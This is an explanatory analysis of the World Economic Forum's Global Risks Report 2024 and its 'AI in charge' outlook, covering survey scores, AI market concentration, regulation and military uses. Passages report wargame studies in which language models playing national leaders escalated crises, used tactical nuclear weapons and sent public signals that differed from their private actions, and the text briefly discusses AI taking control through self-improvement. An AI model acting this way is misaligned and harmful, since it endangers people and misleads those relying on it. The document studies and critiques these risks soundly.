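# The World Economic Forum's 2024 outlook for 2034 and its section "AI in charge"

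## What is the Global Risks Report 2024, and how does it picture 2034?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, is the nineteenth edition of a yearly study of global dangers. The Forum, an organisation based near Geneva and best known for its annual meeting in Davos, counts something as a "global risk" if it could harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. The first chapter covers the two years to 2026, the second covers the ten years to 2034, and the third discusses what governments, companies and citizens might do. The second chapter, "Global Risks 2034: Over the limit", includes a short essay called "AI in charge" on how AI could become a severe danger within the decade.

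### Who made the report, and how

Three Forum staff, Ellissa Cavaciuti-Wishart, Sophie Heading and Kevin Kohler, formed the report's core team. They worked with two partner companies, the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich Insurance Group. In the preface, Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's managing director, thanks both companies for helping to shape "the themes and narrative". The Forum states at the front of the report that the findings come from a collaborative process and do not necessarily represent its own views.

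The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, the Forum's yearly questionnaire to experts and leaders. The survey for this report ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023. It received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490, after dropping duplicates, empty forms and those finished in under two minutes. The Forum uses "expert" broadly. Private-sector respondents made up 48% of the sample, academics 19%, government officials 12%, civil society 10% and international organisations 9%. More than half lived in Europe (38%) or Northern America (18%). The Forum recruited respondents from its own communities and gave every answer equal weight, so business people account for nearly half of each overall score.

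The Global Risks Report 2024 also draws on the views of more than 160 outside experts, gathered through workshops, community meetings and private interviews between May and October 2023, and on contributions from 55 Forum colleagues. The outside experts included Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI. In "AI in charge", the survey supplies only the risk's rank and a list of worries. Most of the section is the drafters' own account of how things might go wrong, based on the interviews and published sources.

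For the central survey question, the Forum listed 34 risks in five categories (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological) and asked people to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. It averaged the ratings into a severity score for each risk over each period, then ranked the risks by score. About 1,310 people answered this part of the survey.

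The Forum did not ask separately how likely each risk was over those horizons, so a rating of 7 could come from someone who thinks a disaster is nearly certain or someone who thinks it unlikely but terrible.

The list includes "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which the Forum defines as intended or unintended harm from advances in AI to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition covers both a biased hiring tool and a runaway superintelligence. The entry was new as a separate item in 2024. The previous round grouped AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering, so there is no comparable earlier score. Several risks that AI contributes to are also listed separately: misinformation, cyber insecurity, surveillance and the concentration of technological power.

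### The decade to 2034

Respondents were more pessimistic about the next ten years than the next two. Asked to describe their outlook for the world in ten years, 46% chose "turbulent", which the Forum defines as upheavals and an elevated risk of global catastrophes, and 17% chose "stormy", with catastrophic risks looming. Together these answers drew 63%, compared with 30% for the two-year outlook. Of the 34 risks, all except inflation also had worse severity scores over ten years than over two.

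Respondents may rate almost every risk as more severe over ten years than over two partly because there is more time for things to go wrong. Comparing the sizes of the increases is therefore more informative about particular risks. Biodiversity loss rises the most, by two full points on the scale, and AI also has one of the largest increases.

On politics, two-thirds of respondents (66%) expect a multipolar or fragmented order, in which large and mid-sized states fight over the rules in their own regions and impose them there. Another 15% expect a contest between two superpowers, 10% a new order led by some other power, and 9% a continuation or revival of the order led by the United States. The World Economic Forum put the two-thirds figure near the top of its press release, *Global Risks 2024* (2024), and attributed it to "global experts"; 981 people answered the question. The finding matters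 for AI because the Forum thinks the most extreme AI risks can only be managed if rival powers agree to hold back, and most of its respondents expect a world where such agreement is scarce.

Behind the individual risks the Forum places four "structural forces", a concept it introduced in this edition. A structural force is a long-term shift that changes how fast and how far risks spread, without being a risk itself. The Forum adapted the idea from foresight exercises such as *Global Trends 2040*, a 2021 study by the US National Intelligence Council. Its four forces are:

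- technological acceleration, the development of general-purpose AI and other emerging technologies;
- geostrategic shifts, meaning changes in who holds power and how concentrated it is;
- climate change, with warming expected to pass 1.5°C by the early to mid-2030s;
- demographic bifurcation, the widening gap between ageing countries and young ones, above all in Africa.

The rest of the chapter consists of four outlooks, each describing how one risk could develop under these forces. In "A 3°C world" the Forum argues that warming could push at least one planetary system, such as an ice sheet or the tropical coral reefs, past a point of no return within ten years, while many societies remain unprepared. "The end of development?" describes a world where the green transition and AI draw jobs and investment towards stable, richer economies and close the usual routes out of poverty elsewhere.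 "Crime wave" describes organised crime spreading through weakened states with the help of new technology. In "AI in charge" the Forum asks whether powerful technologies could destabilise the world's economy and security and put "tech – and its concentrated owners" in charge.

The four outlooks start from risks with very different ten-year rankings. The climate outlook starts from the risk ranked 2nd, the AI outlook from the 6th, the development outlook from the 11th and the crime outlook from the 31st. The Forum chose organised crime because it suspected that respondents were underrating it.

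None of the four outlooks is a forecast. The Forum calls each one "only one of a multiplicity of possibilities" and says that action today could lead somewhere better. It attaches no probability to the AI outlook and no date to any event in it; 2034 is simply ten years after publication. However, "AI in charge" opens by stating that the unchecked spread of powerful AI "will radically reshape economies and societies", and a reader who began there could easily take the section for a prediction. It is better read as a warning about one possible path. Almost nothing that happens by 2034 could prove such a warning wrong, so it is more useful to test the individual steps of the argument.

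### How respondents rated AI

Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 29th of the 34 risks over two years and 6th over ten. No other risk rose as many places between the two lists. The ratings behind the ranks appear only in the report's PDF. The web version of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) has the same running text but omits the boxes and figures.

| Severity rating | Over two years | Over ten years |
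|---|---|---|
| 7 (high) | 5% | 27% |
| 6 | 7% | 24% |
| 5 | 16% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 3 | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 4% |
| 1 (low) | 8% | 2% |

The ten-year severity score is the average of the right-hand column. Multiply each rating by its share of the answers and add up:

(7 × 27 + 6 × 24 + 5 × 22 + 4 × 13 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2) ÷ 100 = 529 ÷ 100 = 5.29

This rounds to the 5.3 that the Forum prints. The same sum for the two-year column gives about 3.6, so the score rises by roughly 1.7 points. The share of respondents choosing 6 or 7 rises from 12% for the next two years to 51% for the next ten, while the share choosing 3 or less falls from 52% to 14%.

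AI's rise from the two-year list to the ten-year list looks larger in ranks than in scores. The two-year scores are close together. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar levers against rivals, ranked 14th with 3.9, only about a third of a point above AI in 29th place. The ten-year scores are only slightly more spread out: 5.9 for the risk in 2nd place, 5.3 for AI in 6th, 4.9 for the risk in 11th and 4.0 for the one in 31st. It is safe to conclude that respondents put AI in the upper part of a long list of risks they expect to be serious, but the scores are too close to determine whether it belongs 6th or 9th.

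The groups of respondents disagreed about how serious a risk AI poses over ten years. Business and government respondents both ranked it 5th, behind four environmental risks. International organisations ranked it 6th, civil society 8th and academics 9th. Academics ranked misinformation, involuntary migration, societal polarisation and cyber insecurity above AI. All five groups put AI in their top ten, but the large share of private-sector respondents helps explain why its overall rank is nearer 5th than 9th. Two of the groups were quite small, with about 127 respondents from international organisations and 152 from civil society.

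The same respondents rated AI low as a risk for 2026 but high for 2034. The World Economic Forum suggests that the ten-year rank reflects the "systemic or even existential" character of the risk as AI spreads through economic, social and political life. This is the Forum's own interpretation, since it did not ask respondents to explain the difference. In the *Global Risks Report 2026*, AI again came near the bottom of the two-year list, at 30th. The Forum suggested that people either see the harm as still distant or see it as part of other, more current risks.

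The 2024 data give the second reading some support. When the Forum asked which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 53% of respondents picked "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", second only to extreme weather. Misinformation also ranked first of the 34 risks over two years. So many respondents were already worried about at least one harm from AI in autumn 2023, but the survey counted their answers about it under another heading.

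Business leaders saw the near term in much the same way. In a separate poll, the Executive Opinion Survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 of them in 113 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI made the top five only in Benin, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The Forum asked a follow-up question of anyone who gave a risk the top rating, so some of what respondents feared is on record. The worries it lists for AI include false information, lost jobs, crime and cyberattacks, discrimination, the use of AI in critical decisions by companies and states, and its use in weapons and war. They also include artificial general intelligence, which the Forum describes as AI able to learn any task that a human or animal can do. The Forum doesn't report how many people named each worry. The 27% therefore combines 7s from respondents thinking about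 unemployment with 7s from those thinking about human extinction.

Respondents who rated the risk from AI at 6 or 7 over ten years could also choose up to three remedies. Of these respondents, 58% chose public awareness and education, 54% national and local regulation, 51% research and development, and 48% global treaties. Only these more worried respondents saw the question, so the figures do not describe the whole sample.

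The Forum builds an argument about markets and war from these worries, using a few terms from each field. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses; the Forum's example is GPT-3. The upstream end of the industry makes these models and the chips and computing power behind them, while companies downstream build applications on the models. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The Forum is concerned about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and about escalation, in which a dispute becomes more violent by intent or by accident. It also fears for strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. The argument starts upstream, where a handful of companies hold most of the market.

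## Who would be in charge, AI systems or the companies that own them?

Most of "AI in charge" is about the companies that own AI systems, although the title suggests that machines might take control. The World Economic Forum's question about tech "and its concentrated owners" covers two separate dangers. The danger that AI systems might escape human direction depends on how capable and controllable they are. The danger from their owners depends on market power and law, and perfectly obedient AI could make it worse because it would do whatever its owner wanted.

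### Could the machines themselves take over?

The Forum gives this possibility little more than one sentence. It warns of "self-improving generative AI models that are handed increasing control over the physical world" and predicts large-scale changes to society as a result. It doesn't explain how the models would improve themselves, who would hand them control, or why people couldn't take it back. It cites one paper in support.

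That paper, *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Taeihagh, 2021), introduces a special issue of a policy journal and covers only "narrow AI", meaning systems for restricted tasks such as playing chess or recognising images. It appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and doesn't discuss generative models or models that improve themselves. Its closest point to self-improvement is that machine-learning systems adjust their decision rules as they take in more data, so their makers often can't predict what they will do. That is a real loss of control and a good reason to worry about driverless cars, but a car misreading an unusual junction is different from AI taking charge. The paper supports the general idea that AI can cause unintended harm, but not the claim about self-improvement.

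Elsewhere in the section, the Forum cites a more relevant source, Promptbreeder. In this 2023 experiment by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues, a language model repeatedly rewrote and tested its own instructions. The Forum uses it to support the claim that the companies producing AI will pull further ahead as they use AI to make the next breakthrough. But Promptbreeder improved only the instructions, not the underlying model.

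AI could also end up in charge simply because people keep delegating decisions to it. Survey respondents worried about AI's role in critical decisions by organisations and states, but the Forum hardly discusses this outside warfare. Taeihagh is more useful here, noting that by 2021 algorithms already helped to diagnose patients, predict crime and score credit, and that people tended to trust automated decisions because they seemed objective. Delegation also makes it unclear who is responsible, because the law usually treats a machine as a tool under its operator's control, and that assumption fails when neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have foreseen the decision. This can go badly without any machine seizing power, if officials approve whatever the software recommends and nobody can explain the result to the person it harms.

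### From concentrated supply to harm downstream

The case against the owners is much more developed. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A few companies and countries dominate the supply chain for AI.
2. High entry costs keep new competitors out.
3. Governments see AI as vital to national security, so they compete to secure supplies and hesitate to restrain the producers.
4. Everyone's dependence on these producers gives them influence over the rules.
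5. The producers put profit before the public interest, and people further down the chain bear the harm.

For the first step, the Forum maps eleven stages of production, from minerals to finished applications, in a diagram that it calls illustrative. These are the main shares it reports:

| Stage | Position reported in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips | ASML, 90% |
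| Design of graphics processors (GPUs) for machine learning | Nvidia, 95% |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, about 56%; Samsung, nearly 12% |
| Memory chips | Samsung, 43% of DRAM and 33% of NAND |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Asia, over 80% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, about 32%; Microsoft, 22% |

These shares measure different things. TSMC's covers contract manufacturing of every kind of chip, including those in phones, so it doesn't measure the company's share of AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft also compete with each other, so a cloud customer has more choice than a buyer in a market where one supplier has 95%. The Forum gives no share for foundation models, the stage that matters most to the argument. It cites only "early signs" that the market tends towards concentration.

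Survey respondents made a similar connection. According to the Forum, they identified only two other risks as drivers of harm from AI: cyber insecurity and the concentration of technological power. These are respondents' beliefs about causes, which are weaker evidence than a case where concentration led to harm.

The barriers to entry in the second step are familiar from other industries. A newcomer has to spend heavily before earning anything, hire from a small pool of specialists, and do without the private data that established companies have collected. The Forum also expects more vertical integration, where a company that makes foundation models moves into applications or joins forces with a cloud provider. An application developer's main supplier may then also be its main competitor.

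The evidence for the third step comes from the Forum's poll of business leaders. In 28 of the 113 economies, respondents named national security as the top objective now guiding innovation and industrial policy. In 19 of those 28, including the United Kingdom and Italy, they thought something else should come first. In the other nine, including the United States, they wanted national security to remain the top objective. The question wasn't specifically about AI, and a quarter of the economies isn't a worldwide pattern. But the argument can hold without many countries, because the United States alone is home to Nvidia and the largest cloud companies. A bigger difficulty is that security fears can also weaken concentration, since a government that fears depending on a foreign supplier may fund a second one at home.

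The Forum offers little evidence of its own that companies influence the rules. It notes that technology companies were quick to cut their responsible-AI teams when they shed staff, but this concerns self-regulation rather than lobbying. Taeihagh makes a stronger case, arguing that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple know far more about their products than regulators do, so regulators come to rely on their expertise. Such companies also lobby and sit on governments' expert groups, which risks regulatory capture, where a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The Forum cites Taeihagh's paper for runaway AI, but the paper supports the Forum's case against the owners much better.

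Most of the harm in the final step is hypothetical. The Forum imagines companies using data from a fitness tracker to target advertising, discriminate in health insurance or monitor employees. It also suggests that a powerful supplier could require a customer, or the customer's country, to accept the blame for errors in exchange for access to its model. A hospital would then be liable if its diagnostic software failed, even though it could not inspect or replace the model.

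Market concentration explains why companies can push liability onto customers better than it explains why they sell fitness data. The power to do that depends on bargaining strength, as does the power to charge high prices. A hundred small companies could sell fitness data as easily as one large company, and might be harder to police, so breaking up the market would do little for privacy without a privacy law.

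### When everyone relies on the same supplier

The Forum also warns that heavy reliance on a small set of foundation models, or on a single cloud provider, could paralyse critical infrastructure, but it doesn't explain how. An attacker who finds a weakness in a shared model can use it against every bank or agency that built on that model, and a faulty update reaches all of them at once. When a shared cloud provider's data centre fails, the applications running there all stop, even if they have nothing else in common.

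Suppose ten hospitals use ten different systems, and each system has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten hospitals use one system with the same reliability, that chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 per day in both cases, but sharing a supplier makes them happen together, when no nearby hospital is working to take the patients.

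Two later outages followed this pattern. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia interrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites, including some in Europe. Neither failure started in an AI model, so the outages support the Forum's point about shared suppliers more than its point about foundation models. The Amazon outage was serious but did not cause lasting paralysis, since services recovered within about a day.

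In a box on quantum computing, the Forum describes another way that many systems could fail together. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, exposing trade secrets and health records and putting banks, power grids and hospitals at risk. Criminals are already copying encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Quantum computing could also "break and remake monopolies over compute power", so today's leading chip companies might not be the ones that benefit. The Forum's gravest scenario, in which rivals discover that someone has secretly built such a machine, is less convincing. The Forum calls this scenario arguably a tail risk and concedes in an endnote that some experts think such progress would be very hard to hide.

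### Poor countries and powerful individuals

The Forum expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Poorer countries may miss out on advances in medicine and productivity, and they have weaker defences against AI-enabled crime and false information. They also have fewer specialists, which makes good regulation harder to write. The Forum adds in its separate outlook on development that generative AI most affects the kinds of office work that companies often send abroad, such as information technology, finance and human resources. A country that hoped to grow by exporting these services could lose that chance before it gained much from AI.

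Some countries have bargaining power of their own. The Forum names Indonesia, Chile and Morocco among the suppliers of critical minerals, Japan and South Korea as holders of intellectual property, and Norway and Singapore as sources of capital. It also thinks India may soon be large enough to take over parts of the supply chain. This usefully corrects the simple picture of winners and losers, but most of these countries are middle-income or rich, and a poor country without minerals has little to trade for access.

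A box called "The unelected billionaire" applies the argument to individuals. The Forum reports that "numerous" respondents worry more about technological power in unelected hands than in government hands, but gives no count. Its example is the use of civilian satellites in the war in Ukraine, apparently a reference to Starlink, the network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In that case, one businessman's decisions could affect military operations even though no voter or parliament had given him that role.

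The Forum also cites Apple's 2023 threat to withdraw FaceTime and iMessage from the United Kingdom as evidence that technology companies now rival states. This example is more awkward for the argument because Apple was resisting proposals that it said would weaken the security of its users' messages. A company's power over a government may therefore sometimes protect the public.

### Has power become more concentrated since 2024?

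Chip manufacturing has clearly become more concentrated. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, up from the 56% in the table above, according to TrendForce research cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung's share fell to 5.9%, just ahead of the Chinese company SMIC's 5.4%, according to a Taiwanese report on the same data, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). People in the supply chain also heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more explicitly in its October earnings call, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Monica Chen, 2026).

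Chip design is less clear-cut. Nvidia still has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. It is also strengthening its hold on inference, or running finished models (Charlene Chen, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, 2026). But Google and Amazon now sell their own AI chips to outside customers, AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue has more than doubled to $6.7 billion, and about 150 companies are developing rival designs.

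Nvidia supplies just over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's share is lower here than the 90% figure, probably because Epoch AI includes chips that Google and Amazon made for their own data centres. The lower share weakens the Forum's picture of a single dominant designer. It weakens the wider argument much less, because Nvidia's strongest challengers are also two of the largest technology companies, and they too depend heavily on TSMC to make their chips.

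Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that Google held the most, mainly in chips it designed itself. The estimates rest partly on company accounts and analysts' reports because there is no public register of chips.

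Everyone else's holdings still grew a great deal. If the world's total doubled every seven months, it grew about eightfold over those 21 months, the five companies' holdings grew about ninefold, and everyone else's grew about sixfold. Outsiders can therefore do much more than they could in 2024, even though they have fallen further behind the leaders.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic could grow quickly. Capital spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year has funded the build-up of computing power. Few newcomers could match that spending, so this figure fits the Forum's claim about entry costs better than any other here.

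The strongest counter-evidence comes from China. The Forum expected the country to pursue its own supply chain, and it has made progress. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of figures from the research firm IDC. US export controls contributed to this shift by keeping Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. National security policy created competitors here, although it may leave the world with two concentrated supply chains instead of one.

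Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, adapt and run. The Forum predicted that open models would increase competition among applications, but it underestimated how much they would increase competition among foundation models. A hospital or ministry that dislikes an American supplier's terms now has a credible alternative. It still needs chips to run the model, so open weights reduce the power of model makers more than that of chip and cloud companies.

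Control within the companies often rests with very few people. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together do at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. But formal control can be weak. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed the decision within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor. The episode suggests that people other than the owners might also be in charge, but the Forum's report, published two months later, didn't discuss it.

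### Licensing, regulation and a climate panel for AI

According to the Forum, about half of the more worried respondents backed regulation and about half backed research, but only 17% chose corporate strategies. Respondents showed little faith in voluntary action, even though business people were the largest group in the survey. The Forum listed the concentration of technological power as a separate risk, for which the most popular remedy was global treaties, at 50%.

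The Forum lists many possible rules, including audits, watermarks on AI-generated content, mandatory incident reports, limits on access to computing power, and licences for the most powerful systems. Three pages earlier, it warns that a licensing regime could entrench existing companies even as it improves oversight, but the Forum never returns to this conflict.

How serious the conflict is depends on who needs a licence. Suppose an application costs $5 million in tests and lawyers. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. A rule covering every AI developer would plainly favour the largest companies, while one covering only the most expensive training runs would affect few small companies, because they can't afford such runs. The narrower rule could still discourage a mid-sized developer from releasing an open-weight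 model, which would remove one of the main checks on the leading companies. Licensing looks defensible by the Forum's own standards only if the threshold is high and competition authorities stay active.

Governments have mostly chosen lighter rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses, requires labels on certain AI-generated content and makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require a licence to train or release such a model. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The United States came close to tiered access to computing power in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped the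 rule that May.

The Forum also repeats a call for an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science for governments. Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed this in the *Financial Times* in October 2023. Suleyman ran an AI company at the time and Schmidt had once run Google, so leading figures in the industry were helping to design its oversight, much as one would expect from the fourth step of the argument. Their involvement is a reason to care about who chooses the panel's members, though it doesn't make the idea a bad one. The Forum wanted the new body to work faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take several years, and suggested that oversight could extend to a registry of crucial AI systems.

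This proposal has come closer to being carried out than most of the others. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and a summary report is due every year. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and it has no power to register systems or inspect companies.

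## How could AI lead to war or mass harm, and what does later evidence show?

The last part of the argument, headed "AI escalation", is about war. The World Economic Forum fears that armies will let weapons choose their own targets, that software will mistake a routine show of force for an attack, and that AI will make nuclear war more likely. A separate box adds that AI might help people with little training make biological weapons. The Forum also expects cyber weapons that act on their own, with unpredictable effects on infrastructure, but gives no source for this. Company power matters less here than in the market argument because governments make most of the decisions.

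### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

The Forum sees a "material chance" that weapons will be able to make lethal decisions on their own, including choosing targets and setting goals. Its reasons are that powerful states have invested heavily in AI-driven weapons, that systems on land, at sea and in the air can already carry out surveillance without human input, and that governments haven't agreed on any rules. It doesn't say how large a chance counts as material.

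Choosing a target is different from setting a goal. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into the radar, so a narrow form of target selection is decades old. A weapon that set its own goals would decide the purpose of an attack. The Forum gives no example of an army that wants such a weapon.

The Forum cites a UN press release, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), to show that rules are missing. It names eight states, including China, India and Russia, for their "notable" abstentions and votes against, but doesn't mention that the resolution passed with 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. Only two of the eight, India and Russia, voted against, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*; the other six abstained. The resolution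 mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and banned nothing, so a state could oppose it without supporting weapons that kill people without human supervision.

Support has stayed broad since then. The full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Two years later it adopted another, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. But these resolutions aren't binding. Binding rules would most likely come from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Those talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a deal.

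For most of 2026, talks on lethal autonomous weapons seemed to be making progress. More than 70 states backed a draft text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

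At the decisive meeting, in Geneva in November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

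The Forum was therefore right that rules were missing, and will probably remain right until at least 2028. There is less evidence about the weapons themselves. The Associated Press reported that activists described a few cases in which armies had used drones that can strike independently, but even the activists did not describe widespread use.

### The Maven system in the Iran war

The most relevant real case is Maven, a system made by the American software company Palantir. It uses AI to help military staff sort intelligence and identify targets, but leaves the final decision to people. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

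The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

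These explanations are compatible. Software can pass on an error from an old database, and a hurried officer can then approve the target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams work at once, so each target may have received far more attention than that, but more targets still take more work to check. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock that day.

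Maven doesn't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and the war had already begun, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI might start a war. It is more relevant to the UN talks, because a treaty that banned only weapons with no human in control would not cover systems like Maven, however little time the human had to decide.

### Could software mistake a signal for an attack?

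The Forum's example is a fighter jet flying close to a rival's airspace. Governments do this to show displeasure or resolve, and officers on the other side usually understand that it isn't the start of a war. AI might not account for these unwritten norms. The Forum calls the potential for miscalculation "high" and cites a 2020 report by the UN's disarmament research institute, but no experiment.

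The worry should be taken seriously because real attacks are rare, so even an accurate system can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If rival jets make 10,000 close approaches and only one is a real attack, a system that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless flights will raise about 100 false alarms along with the real one. People face the same problem, but they can wait and see or telephone the other side, while a system that responds to every alarm within seconds leaves no time for either.

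Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play governments in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* in January 2024, the same month as the Forum's report. They had five models, now long out of date, run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear strikes. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

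Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each played the leader of a nuclear superpower in a Cold War-style confrontation, six times against each rival and once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war.

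No model gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. Deadlines also seemed to change behaviour a great deal. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a time limit.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare. Newspapers reported the 95% figure, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) wrongly describes it as the share of the time that models turned to nuclear weapons.

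One part of Payne's design closely resembles the Forum's example. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only the player whose choice was replaced knew about the accident, while the opponent just saw the attack. In real crises it is also hard to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, even when both sides reason well.

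Payne's results are still weak evidence about real wars. Twenty-one games are very few, especially when divided by model and type of scenario. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to fight on when a real government would have settled. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English. Models can express different values in different languages. Most importantly, the models acted as presidents, so the games bear more directly on the use of AI as an adviser than on software that watches a radar screen.

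Payne's games also had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, testing language models and national security experts on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the study as finding that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* quotes the study itself as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The study also found considerable agreement between the two groups overall. These findings are a good reason not to hand a crisis to a language model, but they don't show that models are always more warlike than people.

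### AI and nuclear weapons

The Forum considers nuclear weapons the gravest military use of AI, with "potentially existential consequences". It first says that AI may in principle offer "the greatest defense" because it can make decisions faster than people. For this claim it cites *Preventing AI Nuclear Armageddon*, by Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

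Parke (2023) argues that leaders in a nuclear crisis already have very little time and that AI would leave them with even less, which makes miscalculation more likely. This holds even if AI only helps with sensors and targeting and never makes a launch decision. Parke's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite warning of American missiles in 1983 and correctly judged it a false alarm. Nothing in the article presents faster decisions as a defence, so the Forum's citation is wrong.

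A better argument for the Forum's claim is that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 of them to work out whether the warning is real. If software cut that to two minutes, the president would have eight more minutes to think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, similarly argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation, provided that people understand its risks better. The extra time helps only if leaders use it to deliberate and don't feel pressed to respond as quickly as the software does.

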